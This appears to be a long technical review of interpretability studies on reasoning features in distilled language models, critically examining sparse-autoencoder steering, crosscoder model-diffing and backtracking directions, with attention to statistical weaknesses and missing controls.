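A feature that passes this test may still not affect what the model does next. Information is decodable if a classifier can predict it from the activations, but the model uses it only if changing it in the activations changes the model's behaviour accordingly. In the pen example, a classifier might detect from the activations that "4 × 2 = 6" is wrong while the model still answers 6.

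Yang and colleagues conclude that language models have some information about whether a step is correct before they write it. The experiment can't establish this, because the encoder reads the finished step before the classifier makes its prediction. The classifier may also compute part of the answer itself, since it is a three-layer network, although the abstract describes the probing as linear.

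Their comparison with the dense vector h shows how much the result depends on the classifier. For the Qwen version on GSM8K, the classifier reaches 72.3% from h and 78.6% from z. Since z is computed from h alone, it can't contain more information about the step than h does. It only presents the information in a form that this classifier learns from more easily. Yang and colleagues suggest that models can't use the information they have about correctness without suitable further training.

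Venhoff and colleagues similarly note that the directions an SAE finds explain variation in the activations but may not be the ones that cause a behaviour. They therefore used the SAE only to classify sentences and trained separate vectors for steering.

Zhang and colleagues did intervene with SAE directions in a distilled model. With w as the direction for reflection, scaled to length 1, they replaced the activation h at the end of each step with

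h' = h − w(w · h)

which removes everything along w. On AIME 2025, the number of reflection steps fell from 90.5 to 73.6, and doubling the component instead of removing it raised the number to 131.0. A second direction, which they chose because it made the model's next-token predictions more certain, cut reflection to 33.8 steps at the cost of one correct answer out of 30.

Editing these directions at the last layer made fewer steps begin with "Wait". No later layer processes the edited activation, so the edit can only change the probabilities for the next token, which is the first word of the next step. The directions could simply be promoting words like "Wait", so the result doesn't show that the model used a judgement about the step it had just finished.

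A more direct experiment would give the student two versions of the pen solution, one with "4 × 2 = 6" and one with "4 × 2 = 8", and find a middle-layer feature whose strength differs between them at the end of the step. It would then swap the feature's strength between the versions. If the model uses the feature to detect mistakes, it should correct the wrong version less often and start to question the right one. Changing an unrelated feature by the same amount should have neither effect.

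## What happens to answers when features are amplified or removed

Researchers often call a feature "causal" when editing it changes the model's output. This can mean that the edit changes the next word (for instance, by making the model more likely to write "Wait"), the length and style of the whole chain of thought, or whether the final answer is right. Evidence for one of these effects is weak evidence for the others.

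Galichin and colleagues give two pairs of transcripts from the distilled 8B model, each comparing an answer with and without steering. When asked how many r's are in "strawberry", the unsteered model answered "three" in four sentences. With a feature amplified, it recounted the letters several times, switched between two and three, and ended with the same answer. In a problem about a toy with exchangeable parts, the unsteered model left out the bald version of the toy, multiplied wrongly and answered 24. The steered model included the bald version and got the correct answer, 64. Both pairs differ in length and style, and the second also differs in correctness, but single pairs like these could differ by chance.

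Style can also change a lot with little effect on correctness. When Zhang and colleagues cut the 1.5B student's reflection steps by more than half, it gave one fewer correct answer.

### Amplifying features in the 8B student

Galichin and colleagues first amplified each of their 46 hand-picked features on MATH-500, adding twice the feature's maximum strength at every token. Only nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point. Another 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to two points, and the other eight lowered it by up to four.

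The researchers then tested the nine best features on three benchmarks, along with feature 3942, which made responses much shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. The paper gives results for seven of these ten features. The percentages are accuracies, and the last three columns show the average chain-of-thought length in thousands of tokens.

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Length, AIME | Length, MATH | Length, GPQA |
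|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12.4 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11.1 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 14.7 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| 16441 | 60.0% | 95.0% | 54.0% | 14.0 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14.1 | 4.7 | 9.0 |
| 25953 | 60.0% | 94.2% | 53.0% | 12.8 | 4.2 | 8.1 |
| 46691 | 56.7% | 94.2% | 54.0% | 14.0 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12.0 | 3.6 | 7.5 |

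According to the paper, seven of the ten features consistently improved both performance and reasoning depth. In the published results, only five did so on all three benchmarks, because feature 61104 shortened the reasoning chains and feature 3942 also lowered two of the scores.

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 53.3% to 66.7% is a change from 16 correct answers to 20. The strongest evidence for steering would be if it fixed four problems and broke none. Even then, if steering had no real effect and each of the four changes was equally likely to be an improvement or a new mistake, all four would be improvements one time in 16. If steering instead fixed six problems and broke two, a result at least that good would occur by chance about 14% of the time. Feature 61104 was also the best of ten, which makes a lucky result more likely.

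All the features are compared with a single baseline. Every feature in the table beat it on AIME, even feature 3942, which did worse than the baseline on the other two benchmarks. The unsteered student's AIME score may therefore have been low by chance. Repeated runs would show whether it was, but the paper reports none for steering.

It is also unclear whether the baseline scores come from single attempts or majority votes. The steering results are labelled maj@4, a majority vote over four answers per problem. In the experiment with banned words, the same baseline scores are labelled pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt. Voting usually raises accuracy, so if the baseline came from single attempts and the steered scores from votes, part of the gain would come from the voting.

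MATH-500 has more problems, but Galichin and colleagues used it to choose both the steering strength and the features. Picking the nine best of 46 features favours those that did well by chance, so their later scores on the same problems are probably too high. The largest gain, 2.2 points for feature 4395, is 11 problems out of 500. For comparison, banning ten random words lowered the score by 3.8 points on average, and the researchers describe the effects of the random bans as not statistically significant.

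GPQA Diamond is a cleaner test because it was not used in the selection. Six of the features raised the score by one to four points, or two to eight of its 198 questions. A score of 50% on that many questions has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the largest gain is roughly one standard error.

The most important missing control is amplifying random features, which Galichin and colleagues never did on the benchmarks. Without that comparison, even a reliable gain wouldn't show that the effect is specific to reasoning features, because shifting the activations in an unrelated direction might help just as much.

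The results count against the explanation that steering helps by lengthening the student model's chains of thought. Steering with feature 61104 produced the largest gain on AIME, yet the chains were slightly shorter than the baseline's on all three benchmarks. Feature 4395 produced the longest chains on AIME, and the model solved one more problem than the baseline. Feature 16778 lengthened the chains on MATH-500 by 20.5%, and the model solved four more of the 500 problems.

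Feature 61104 is also the one the researchers labelled "uncertainty" by hand. If amplifying it made the student more doubtful, the student would probably check its work more and produce longer chains of reasoning. The label doesn't explain the feature's gain on AIME, if that gain is real.

### A small test on Gemma

Ma and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, Google's ordinary chat model. They amplified the three features that best separated mathematical chains of thought from general text, again at twice the maximum strength.

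| Feature amplified | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Ma and colleagues summarise these results as minimal changes or degradations, which understates the drop on GPQA. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Two of the steered models scored below that, probably because they often failed to give a usable answer. When steering damages the output this much, the score is weak evidence of what the feature does under weaker steering.

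This experiment doesn't refute the results on the 8B student. Gemma is not a distilled reasoning model, and its features came from a different SAE and a different selection method. More importantly, Galichin and colleagues tuned the strength on their own model and reported features that had already done well, while Ma and colleagues took their top three without such screening. Strength matters a great deal in these experiments. Goodfire saw R1 return to its original behaviour when it amplified some features too far. The two sets of results may well be compatible, since most of the 46 features didn't raise the 8B student's accuracy either.

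Ma and colleagues also argue that accuracy is a poor test of what a feature represents, because earlier work had raised scores on these benchmarks with simple changes to the wording. A feature that only promotes the word "wait" could improve some answers by making the model continue, even though the feature doesn't represent doubt.

### Steering towards a chosen strategy

Fang and colleagues mainly tested whether steering changes the style of the reasoning. They had the model continue each of a set of partly written responses for 512 tokens, once with a feature amplified and once without. The model always generated the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the differences. Three language models then voted on whether the steered text showed the intended strategy more clearly. Their verdicts matched those of human annotators 82% of the time.

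The table gives the 8B student's success rates on AIME problems. The alternatives to SAE steering were raising the logits of the strategy's keywords, inserting a written instruction into the chain of thought, and steering with the difference between average activations on passages with and without the strategy.

| Strategy | Keyword logits | Written instruction | Difference vector | SAE feature |
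|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | 21% | 56% | 69% | 88% |
| Planning | 49% | 49% | 82% | 86% |
| Backtracking | 30% | 21% | 67% | 69% |
| Verifying by another method | 27% | 21% | 48% | 76% |
| Reasoning from a hypothesis | 32% | 39% | 34% | 41% |

These effects are much clearer than the changes in accuracy. Fang and colleagues chose the features on 50 responses from older AIME competitions and tested them on 200 new ones, so they avoided selecting and scoring on the same material. But the advantage over the difference vector varies a lot. It is 28 points for verification and only two for backtracking, though it was 17 for backtracking on GPQA.

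Because the edit is at the last layer, it changes each token's logit by a fixed multiple of the logit-lens value that Fang and colleagues used to select the features, apart from the effect of a final normalisation step. Steering therefore shifts a given token's logit by nearly the same amount at every step. Raising the keywords' logits does this too, but for only a few tokens.

In this experiment, changing next-word probabilities was enough to change the student's strategy over several hundred tokens. The SAE feature supplied a better list of words to promote than the keywords did, but the rest of the change came from the student continuing from its own altered text. The result doesn't show that the student has an internal switch for verification or backtracking.

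Fang and colleagues also report that steering corrected some chains of thought and raised accuracy by seven points. In these runs the model sampled its tokens at random, so continuing a failed attempt again without steering could sometimes produce the right answer. How much of the gain is due to the features depends on how often the same attempts would recover this way.

### Removing the most active features

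*Thinking vs. NoThinking* describes the opposite intervention, weakening features in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The researchers trained an SAE on the model's chains of thought and selected the three features with the highest total activation, meaning strength summed over all tokens, on 40 competition problems.

While the model was writing its chain of thought, the researchers multiplied one feature's strength by 1 − α, trying values of α from 0.1, which weakens the feature slightly, to 1, which removes it. The paper doesn't specify which value its main results refer to.

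| Change after suppressing the feature | 28634 | 4416 | 8893 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases such as "wait" and "let me", per 1,000 tokens | +34.2 | −19.4 | −4.3 |
| LaTeX formulas, per 1,000 tokens | −40.3 | −35.2 | −29.5 |
| Length of the output | +454% | +410% | +107% |
| Different words as a share of all tokens | −63% | −37% | −42% |
| Share of boxed final answers retained | 0% | 10% | 0% |

LaTeX is the code the model uses to write formulas, and the box is the standard format for a final answer. The paper concludes that the same features support both reasoning and formal notation, and that the model compensates for a missing reasoning feature by writing more.

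The paper doesn't report whether the answers were correct, so it can't show how much reasoning ability the model lost. When the box is missing, the model may have failed to solve the problem, solved it but left out the box, or never stopped thinking. The last explanation seems most likely for features 28634 and 4416, because suppressing either one made the outputs more than five times as long. The researchers suppressed features only inside the thinking section, so a model that had left that section would have written its final answer without the suppression.

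Longer output may also explain the loss of formulas, since the model may have written about as many as before but with much more text around them. If the output becomes 5.5 times as long and contains the same number of formulas, the number per 1,000 tokens falls by 82%. Suppose the unsteered model wrote 50 formulas per 1,000 tokens (the paper doesn't give the real figure). The extra length alone would then lower the rate by 41 for feature 28634, 40 for feature 4416 and 26 for feature 8893. The reported falls are similar, at 40, 35 and 30.

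The share of distinct words is also hard to interpret, because it falls as any text gets longer and common words recur. Broken notation is evidence of damage only if it still appears in outputs of normal length.

The choice of features is another problem. Feature 4416 had an average strength of about 74, while the average for the 20 most active features was about 9. A feature this strong is probably active on a large share of tokens, and removing it could push the activations far outside their normal range. The researchers did not suppress an equally active feature unrelated to reasoning as a control.

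It is also unclear whether the intervention changed the original activation or the SAE's reconstruction of it. If it changed the reconstruction, a run with α = 0 would show how much of the damage comes from reconstruction error.

To separate lost reasoning from lost formatting, an experimenter could end the thinking section after a normal number of tokens, let the model answer with no features suppressed, and score the answer whether or not it is boxed. If suppressing feature 4416 during thinking lowered this score much more than suppressing an equally active control feature did, that would be good evidence that the model needs feature 4416 to solve the problem.

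### Training a model through an SAE

Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Resa*, used an SAE to change the model permanently. They worked with the 1.5B Qwen student and claim that their method extracts reasoning abilities with an SAE and instils them in a model. The training data are questions with verified answers and no chains of thought. Between the tags that normally enclose the reasoning, the text contains only the answer. The method has these steps:

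1. Train an SAE on a source model's activations while it processes these texts. The source is either the student itself or a version of it with extra reinforcement learning.
2. Freeze the SAE and insert it into the student after one layer, so that the later layers receive the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation.
3. Add small trainable matrices, called low-rank adapters, to the student's layers. Train only these, so that the student's next-token probabilities with the SAE inserted come close to those without it.
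4. Remove the SAE and test the student with its adapters.

The results are averages over six mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Version of the 1.5B student | Average score |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 41.2% |
| With extra reinforcement learning | 48.2% |
| *Resa*, SAE adapted to the reinforcement-learned version | 47.3% |
| *Resa*, new SAE trained on the student itself | 48.1% |
| *Resa*, ready-made SAE from EleutherAI | 45.0% |
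| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers | 39.0% |

Wang and colleagues put the training cost at about one dollar, so the method may be useful in practice. But it reveals little about the features, because the researchers never select, amplify or remove one. They only train the student to tolerate the SAE's reconstruction errors, and training it to tolerate some other distortion might have the same benefit. The ablations compare training modes, source models and layers, but they don't include an SAE with random features or noise of the same size.

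Wang and colleagues treat the poor result of ordinary fine-tuning as evidence that the SAE is essential, but the two methods also have different objectives. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the student to write the answer where its reasoning should be, which could easily make the student worse. *Resa* compares the student's predictions with and without the SAE, so it doesn't directly teach the student to skip its chain of thought.

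The scores also vary a lot during training. One *Resa* model scored 49.0% at step 2,500 and 43.6% at step 3,000. The paper's main comparison uses the best of the model's ten saved checkpoints. The average across all ten is 44.6%, which is still above the unmodified student's 41.2%, but this gain is less than half the gain at the best checkpoint.

Wang and colleagues tried to connect the gains to particular features. They counted a feature as a "reasoning feature" if it was active at both tags around the thinking section and nowhere else in the system prompt. This definition would include a feature that merely detects the tags. They trained 26 models, each with the SAE at a different layer. The best model averaged 49.4% and used layer 18, which had no reasoning features. Layer 19 had the most, five, and its model scored 47.7%. Across all 26 layers, the correlation between the number of reasoning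 features and the score is about −0.2.

The researchers acknowledge that the feature count at a single layer doesn't predict the score, but argue that the overall patterns match. They fitted three clusters of layers to the feature counts and three to the scores. The count clusters are centred near layers 5, 15 and 23, and the score clusters near layers 6, 15 and 23. However, dividing layers 2 to 27 into three equal blocks also gives centres near 6, 15 and 23. Since the scores differ by less than four points across all the layers, one would expect roughly this match even if the features had no connection to the gains.

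## Whether reasoning features are new in the distilled model

Distillation taught the 8B student to write in a new way, but the student may do this with features that Llama-3.1-8B already had. Galichin and colleagues conclude that their reasoning features are present only in models with reasoning capabilities. This could mean several things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
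|---|---|
| The behaviour is more frequent | The student backtracks more often than models without this training |
| The SAE had not listed the feature before | An SAE trained on the base model has no matching direction |
| The direction is old but newly used | The base model has the direction, but only the student turns it into backtracking |
| The direction is new | The base model makes no use of the direction on any text |

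The change in how often reasoning behaviours occur is the easiest to establish. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compared five of DeepSeek's distilled models with five baseline models on 100 tasks. The distilled models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences per answer, and the baseline models wrote 14.4. The distilled models also spent a larger share of their sentences on backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples, but similar shares on setting up the problem and on deduction. However, a behaviour can become more frequent without any new feature, for instance if training only makes an existing feature active more often.

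### Stage-wise model diffing

Model diffing means comparing the internals of a model before and after fine-tuning. Differences between SAEs trained separately on each model may not reflect differences between the models, because two large SAEs often learn different features even from the same model. Stage-wise diffing, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, instead trains one SAE and then continues its training on a different model or different text. If a feature appears only after one of these changes, that change plausibly caused it.

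Galichin and colleagues trained the first SAE on Llama-3.1-8B with web text from SlimPajama. They then switched the model to the 8B student and the text to R1's solutions, once in each order. Each continuation used 30% as many tokens as training from scratch. They counted a feature as present if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any direction in the SAE's dictionary. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

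| Model | Text | Starting point | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Web text | From scratch | 0% |
| Base | R1's solutions | SAE for the base model and web text | 4% |
| Student | Web text | SAE for the base model and web text | 0% |
| Student | R1's solutions | SAE for the base model and R1's solutions | 60% |
| Student | R1's solutions | SAE for the student and web text | 51% |

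About two of the 46 hand-picked features appeared when the base model read R1's solutions, compared with more than twenty when the distilled model read them. Galichin and colleagues take this as evidence that the features emerge only after reasoning fine-tuning, and that neither R1's solutions nor the distilled model is enough on its own to produce them.

### Missing from the dictionary or missing from the model

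The 46 features came from an SAE trained on the student, yet the student scored 0% on web text, because an SAE can leave out directions that its training text doesn't use. The base model's 0% on web text is therefore no evidence that it lacks those features.

When both models were given the same text, R1's solutions, the base model's SAE found 4% of the features and the student's SAEs found 51–60%. This large difference suggests that the student's activations on this text vary more strongly, or more consistently, along these directions. But the base model's SAE had one continuation after its initial training, while the student's SAEs had two. Training the base model's SAE for a second continuation on R1's solutions would make the comparison fair.

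The test missed at least 40% of the hand-picked features even with the right model and the right text. Galichin and colleagues think this is probably because they fine-tuned the SAEs rather than training them from scratch. They acknowledge that their method can produce both false negatives and false positives, and that the 0.7 threshold may miss a feature whose direction rotates during fine-tuning.

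A cosine threshold of 0.7, or an angle of about 46 degrees, is strict in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. A base-model direction with a cosine of 0.65 to one of the 46 features would be closely related to it, but the test would still count that feature as absent from the base model.

The test can also miss a direction that the base model's SAE has divided among several features. Suppose the student's direction for "doubting a calculation" is an equal-weighted sum of three features at right angles to each other. Each feature has a cosine of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with that direction. The test then counts the direction as absent, although the three features together rebuild it exactly.

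An experimenter could avoid these problems by not using an SAE for the base model. Both models would read the same chain of thought, and the experimenter would measure the base model's activations along each of the 46 directions. If the values along a direction rose and fell with the distilled model's, the base model would have that direction too, whether or not its SAE has a feature for it.

### Crosscoders

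A crosscoder also avoids matching two dictionaries, because it trains a single SAE on both models at once. Each feature has one strength for a given token but a separate direction in each model. With a_A and a_B for the activations of the base model and the distilled model on the same token, the crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc,A a_A + W_enc,B a_B + b_enc)

â_A = W_dec,A f + b_A

â_B = W_dec,B f + b_B

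If a feature helps to rebuild only the distilled model's activations, training should shrink its direction in the base model towards zero. The length of a feature's two directions therefore indicates which model it belongs to. Baek and Tegmark measure this with the relative decoder norm of feature k and a version of it that runs from 0 to 1:

RDN = ‖W_dec,B,k‖₁ / ‖W_dec,A,k‖₁

NRN = RDN / (1 + RDN)

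The subscript 1 means that length is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A feature whose vector has length 3 in the distilled model and 1 in the base model has an RDN of 3 and an NRN of 0.75. An NRN of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong in both models, and values near 1 suggest that it exists only in the distilled model.

They trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on the distilled Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and their base models. The training text was 200 million tokens of R1's solutions and 200 million tokens of general text, and the activations came from the middle of each model. Most features had an NRN near 0.5, and the number of features fell exponentially towards both ends of the scale. By this measure, each distilled model shares most of its features with its base model, and a small group seems specific to the distilled model. GPT-4o-mini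 labelled the 100 features with the highest NRN, including features for self-reflection and for verifying a calculation.

The average NRN was noticeably higher for the 14B model than for the smaller ones. Baek and Tegmark see this as a sign that larger distilled models may have more unique features.

To test whether the features affect the output, the researchers removed some that were often active at words such as "Wait", "Therefore", "Alternatively" and "However" and had an NRN above 0.5. This clearly lowered the logits of these words in the distilled model but left them almost unchanged in the base model.

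The way the features were chosen partly explains this asymmetry. An NRN above 0.5 means the feature's direction is longer in the distilled model, so removing the feature changes that model's activations more. At an NRN of 0.75, the experiment subtracts a vector three times as long from the distilled model as from the base model. The selection also includes features whose directions are nearly the same length in both models, such as those with an NRN of 0.51, so the result isn't specific to features unique to the distilled model. Removing vectors of equal length from both models would better test whether the distilled model depends more on the features.

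Some of the 100 features with the lowest NRN, which should belong mainly to the base model, were also active on reasoning text. Baek and Tegmark believe these features only detect the word "wait", because steering with them did not make the base model correct itself more, removing reasoning features hardly affected the base model, and the base model rarely corrects itself. They may be right, but the features on the distilled side could also be word detectors. The word-insertion test that Ma and colleagues used on the 8B student would help check both groups.

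Steering with a single feature did visibly change the distilled model's output. One feature made the model check its answer to "What is 5-1?" again and again, and another made it solve a number sequence in a few lines without reconsidering. These are individual transcripts, so they don't show how reliably steering works.

Distillation also seems to rearrange the representations that the base and distilled models share. In a well-organised space of activations, the step from "man" to "woman" should be similar to the step from "king" to "queen". Baek and Tegmark found that the 14B distilled model fit this pattern better than its base model for every type of word relation they tested, while at 1.5B the base model generally fit it better. These relations have little to do with reasoning, but the apparent shift is another reason to expect a fixed cosine threshold to miss some matches.

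### How shared features can look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two ways the usual sparsity penalty can make a feature look specific to the fine-tuned model when both models have it. The penalty for an active feature is its strength times the summed lengths of its two directions, one for each model.

The researchers call one of them complete shrinkage. As in an ordinary SAE, the penalty subtracts λ/2 from each contribution and sets anything smaller to zero, but here it does so separately for each model. If λ is 0.4, each contribution loses 0.2. When a direction contributes 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.15 in the base model, the crosscoder therefore rebuilds 0.8 and 0. The NRN is then 1, which wrongly suggests that the direction is absent from the base model. The penalty also distorts the NRN when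 both contributions survive, but less severely. If the contributions are 1 and 0.5, the crosscoder rebuilds 0.8 and 0.3, and the NRN is 0.73 when it should be 0.67.

The other problem, latent decoupling, can occur even if a direction is equally strong in both models. A shared feature with strength f and a direction of length 1 in each model has a penalty of 2f. Splitting it into two features of strength f, one for the fine-tuned model and one for the base model, gives the same total penalty and rebuilds the activations equally well, so the loss doesn't favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific features, one for each model, whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

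To detect these errors, they developed a check called latent scaling. It takes the feature's direction in the fine-tuned model and finds the multiple β that best explains the base model's activations:

β_base = the value of β that minimises Σ_i ‖β f(x_i) d_tuned − a_base(x_i)‖²

They compute β_tuned the same way from the fine-tuned model's activations, then divide β_base by it. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Repeating the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error shows which of the problems has occurred.

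Minder and colleagues used the check on Gemma 2 2B and its chat-tuned version. In the ordinary crosscoder, 3,176 features appeared to be specific to the chat model, but most of them failed the check. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, a form of Top-K that picks the strongest features across a whole batch of text. A shared feature takes up one of the limited places instead of the two that separate features would need, which pushes training towards the shared one. Most of the features that appeared specific to the chat model in this version passed the check. They saw similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in a model trained for reasoning by reinforcement learning.

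Baek and Tegmark used the kind of penalty that causes these errors, and their paper appeared a month before the check. The errors mostly make shared features look unique, so their finding that most features are shared is fairly reliable, but there could be far fewer features specific to the distilled models than it seems. The 14B model's higher average NRN is also hard to interpret, because Minder and colleagues found that larger activations in a fine-tuned model shift the whole distribution towards that model.

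Even a better crosscoder can't determine whether a direction is new. Suppose the base model uses a direction when a character in a story changes her mind, and the student also uses it when its own calculation looks wrong. At the tokens of that calculation, only the student's activation contains the direction. A crosscoder feature has one strength for both models, so representing these tokens requires a student-only feature, even though the base model already uses the direction elsewhere. Minder and colleagues list this as an open problem.

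Crosscoders may also capture less of a long chain of thought than of a short chat answer. In the Gemma experiment, the crosscoder's features explained the start of the chat model's responses well. Over full responses, however, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the features did. The distilled model writes thousands of tokens, so much of what distillation changed could lie in the part that a crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

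### A backtracking direction from the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, tested directly whether the base model of the 8B student has a direction connected with backtracking. They used no SAE, so a missing dictionary entry could not affect the result. Their method has these steps:

1. The student answers 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marks the sentences in which it backtracks.
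2. Both models read the student's answers, and the researchers record the activations at layer 10.
3. For each backtracking sentence, they take the activations 13 to 8 tokens before it begins. This stretch usually covers the beginning of the previous sentence.
4. For each model, they average these activations and subtract the average for sentences in general.

This gives one steering vector from the base model and one from the student. Neither can simply encode the word "Wait", because both come from tokens before it. For the student, vectors from these earlier tokens also worked better than vectors from the backtracking sentence itself.

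The researchers then added each vector to each model as it generated text, and measured backtracking by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm".

| Model that receives the vector | Vector from the base model | Vector from the student |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | No backtracking |
| Student | Much more backtracking | Much more backtracking |

The vector from the base model worked about as well in the student as the student's own vector. The cosine similarity between the two was about 0.74, which would just pass the threshold Galichin and colleagues used. But a high cosine is not surprising when two closely related models read the same text. It would be more informative to compare it with the similarity between the two models' vectors for an unrelated behaviour, such as deduction.

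The comparisons with other vectors are stronger evidence. Adding random noise, the average activation, or vectors for deduction or problem setup had much smaller effects on the student, as did amplifying the existing activation. Noise did make the student write "wait" somewhat more often, so part of any increase may come from disturbing the activations in general.

Ward and colleagues also used the logit lens to check whether the vector simply promotes the words "wait" and "but". The layer 10 vector from the base model did not directly raise the logits of these words. Vectors from later layers could, but they were less effective for steering. This is an advantage over the last-layer experiments on reflection, in which the edited directions may have only promoted "Wait". Later layers could still turn the layer 10 signal into a simple preference for the word, so the vector does not necessarily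 represent a judgement that something is wrong.

Counting words is a rough way to measure backtracking. On unsteered text, GPT-4o labeled 63% of the sentences flagged by the word count as backtracking, and the count found 65% of all the sentences GPT-4o labeled that way. Under the strongest steering the researchers checked, GPT-4o labeled only 48% of the flagged sentences as backtracking. When the researchers judged flagged sentences themselves, they agreed that about 83% were backtracking.

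The measure matters most for the base model, because that model might express a change of approach without "wait" or "hmm". It also doesn't write in the distilled model's hesitant first-person style, so it may have few occasions to use these words in its own text. One could test this by steering the base model while it continues the distilled model's unfinished chains of thought, and having readers look for any change of approach.

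In unsteered text, the student's activations extend along the backtracking direction at many tokens where no backtracking follows, and the student sometimes backtracks when they don't. Steering needed moderate strengths to have an effect. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction is one of several signals that together make the student backtrack, and they describe their result as an existence proof from a single model.

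### Steering the base model through a whole solution

If the base model already has most of the abilities behind the student's reasoning, it should solve more problems when something else selects which ability to use. Venhoff and colleagues tested this with a hybrid in which the base model generates the text and a reasoning model guides it.

They used the sentence categories from their small SAEs to collect examples of each kind of reasoning step. For each category, they then trained a steering vector that makes the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, they added the vectors at layer 12. They also trained one general vector for traits shared by all the reasoning text, such as writing in the first person.

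As the base model generates text, the reasoning model processes the same text, and its SAE determines which category should come next. The hybrid tries the corresponding vector at several strengths and over several stretches of recent tokens, without changing the base model's weights. It then keeps the next token to which the reasoning model gives the highest probability.

The researchers report how much of the difference between the two models the hybrid recovers:

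gap recovery = (hybrid score − base score) / (reasoning model's score − base score)

This table gives the results on MATH-500. QwQ-32B learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and the other reasoning models are distilled.

| Reasoning model | Base model's score | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% |
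| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

For the Llama pair, the hybrid solved only nine more of the 500 problems than the base model. But on the easier GSM8K, it raised the score from 37.8% to 63.4%, recovering 56% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues concluded from the larger models that reasoning training mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has.

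Their control experiments with QwQ-32B weaken that conclusion somewhat. The general vector alone raised the score from 63.4% to 76.8%, nearly two thirds of the hybrid's gain. Replacing the category vectors with random ones gave 77.2%, and choosing the categories at random gave 77.8%. Applying the right vectors at the right moments therefore contributed about seven points of the 21-point gain. The rest could come largely from a change of style or format that lets the base model answer properly.

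The reasoning model also selects among candidate tokens, so it contributes more than timing. The researchers argue that 15 vectors can't hold enough information to answer hundreds of problems. But the reasoning model makes a new choice at each steered token, so the number of vectors doesn't limit how much information it adds. A useful control would have the reasoning model choose in the same way among several tokens sampled from the unsteered base model.

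Venhoff and colleagues suggest that less clean steering directions may explain the lower gains for the smaller models. They think distillation, too, may mainly teach a model when to use each reasoning strategy. The small gain for the Llama pair on MATH-500 gives this idea little support. But it is also weak evidence that the student has new mechanisms, since the base model might have an ability that a vector at one layer can't bring out.

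### New processing of old directions

Any new mechanisms that distillation created could still use directions already present in the base model. Distillation may have trained the student to backtrack in response to a signal that the base model already computes at layer 10. That would explain why the base model's vector works in the student but not in the base model, and why steering the base model recovers so little of the student's ability on MATH-500. Of the four claims about what distillation changed inside the 8B student, the best supported is therefore that it gave an old direction a new use, although the evidence covers only one direction. There is also good evidence that the student backtracks more often and that the features are absent from the base model's SAE, but both findings are compatible with old directions.

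It remains unproven that the 46 features have new directions. They come from layer 19, nine layers above the direction that Ward and colleagues found, so the student's new processing could produce them even if their input signal already existed in the base model. Latent scaling could test this by measuring how much the 46 directions from the student's SAE explain of the base model's activations. The test text should include both R1's solutions and hesitant human writing, such as forum posts in which people correct their own calculations. A direction that explained nothing in the base model on any of this text would be a good candidate for a new one.

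## What makes the model write "Wait"

The 8B student's backtracking draws partly on a direction that its base model already had, but that doesn't explain how the direction leads the model to write "Wait". In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) looked for features in the 8B student that change the probability of "wait" just before the model writes it. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) traced a single "Wait" in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B back through the network to the prompt.

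### Scoring features by their effect on the next word

Troitskii and colleagues trained crosscoders on the 8B student and its base model, with 32,768 features for the residual stream after layer 15. They cut off each of the student's answers to reasoning problems right before a "wait". For a cut-off text x, M(x) is the total probability that the student gives to the various spellings of "wait" as the next token.

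The obvious way to score a feature is to set it to zero and see how far M falls, but this takes 32,769 runs of the model for every text. The researchers instead estimated all the scores at once, with a method they call latent attribution:

score_j = f_j(x) · (d_j · ∇M(x))

Here f_j(x) is the strength of feature j at the last token, and d_j is its direction in the student. The gradient ∇M(x) is the rate at which M changes with each entry of the activation. If a feature has strength 4, and moving the activation one unit along its direction raises the probability of "wait" by 0.02, its score is 4 × 0.02 = 0.08. Removing the feature should then lower the probability by about eight percentage points. A feature with a negative score makes the word less likely.

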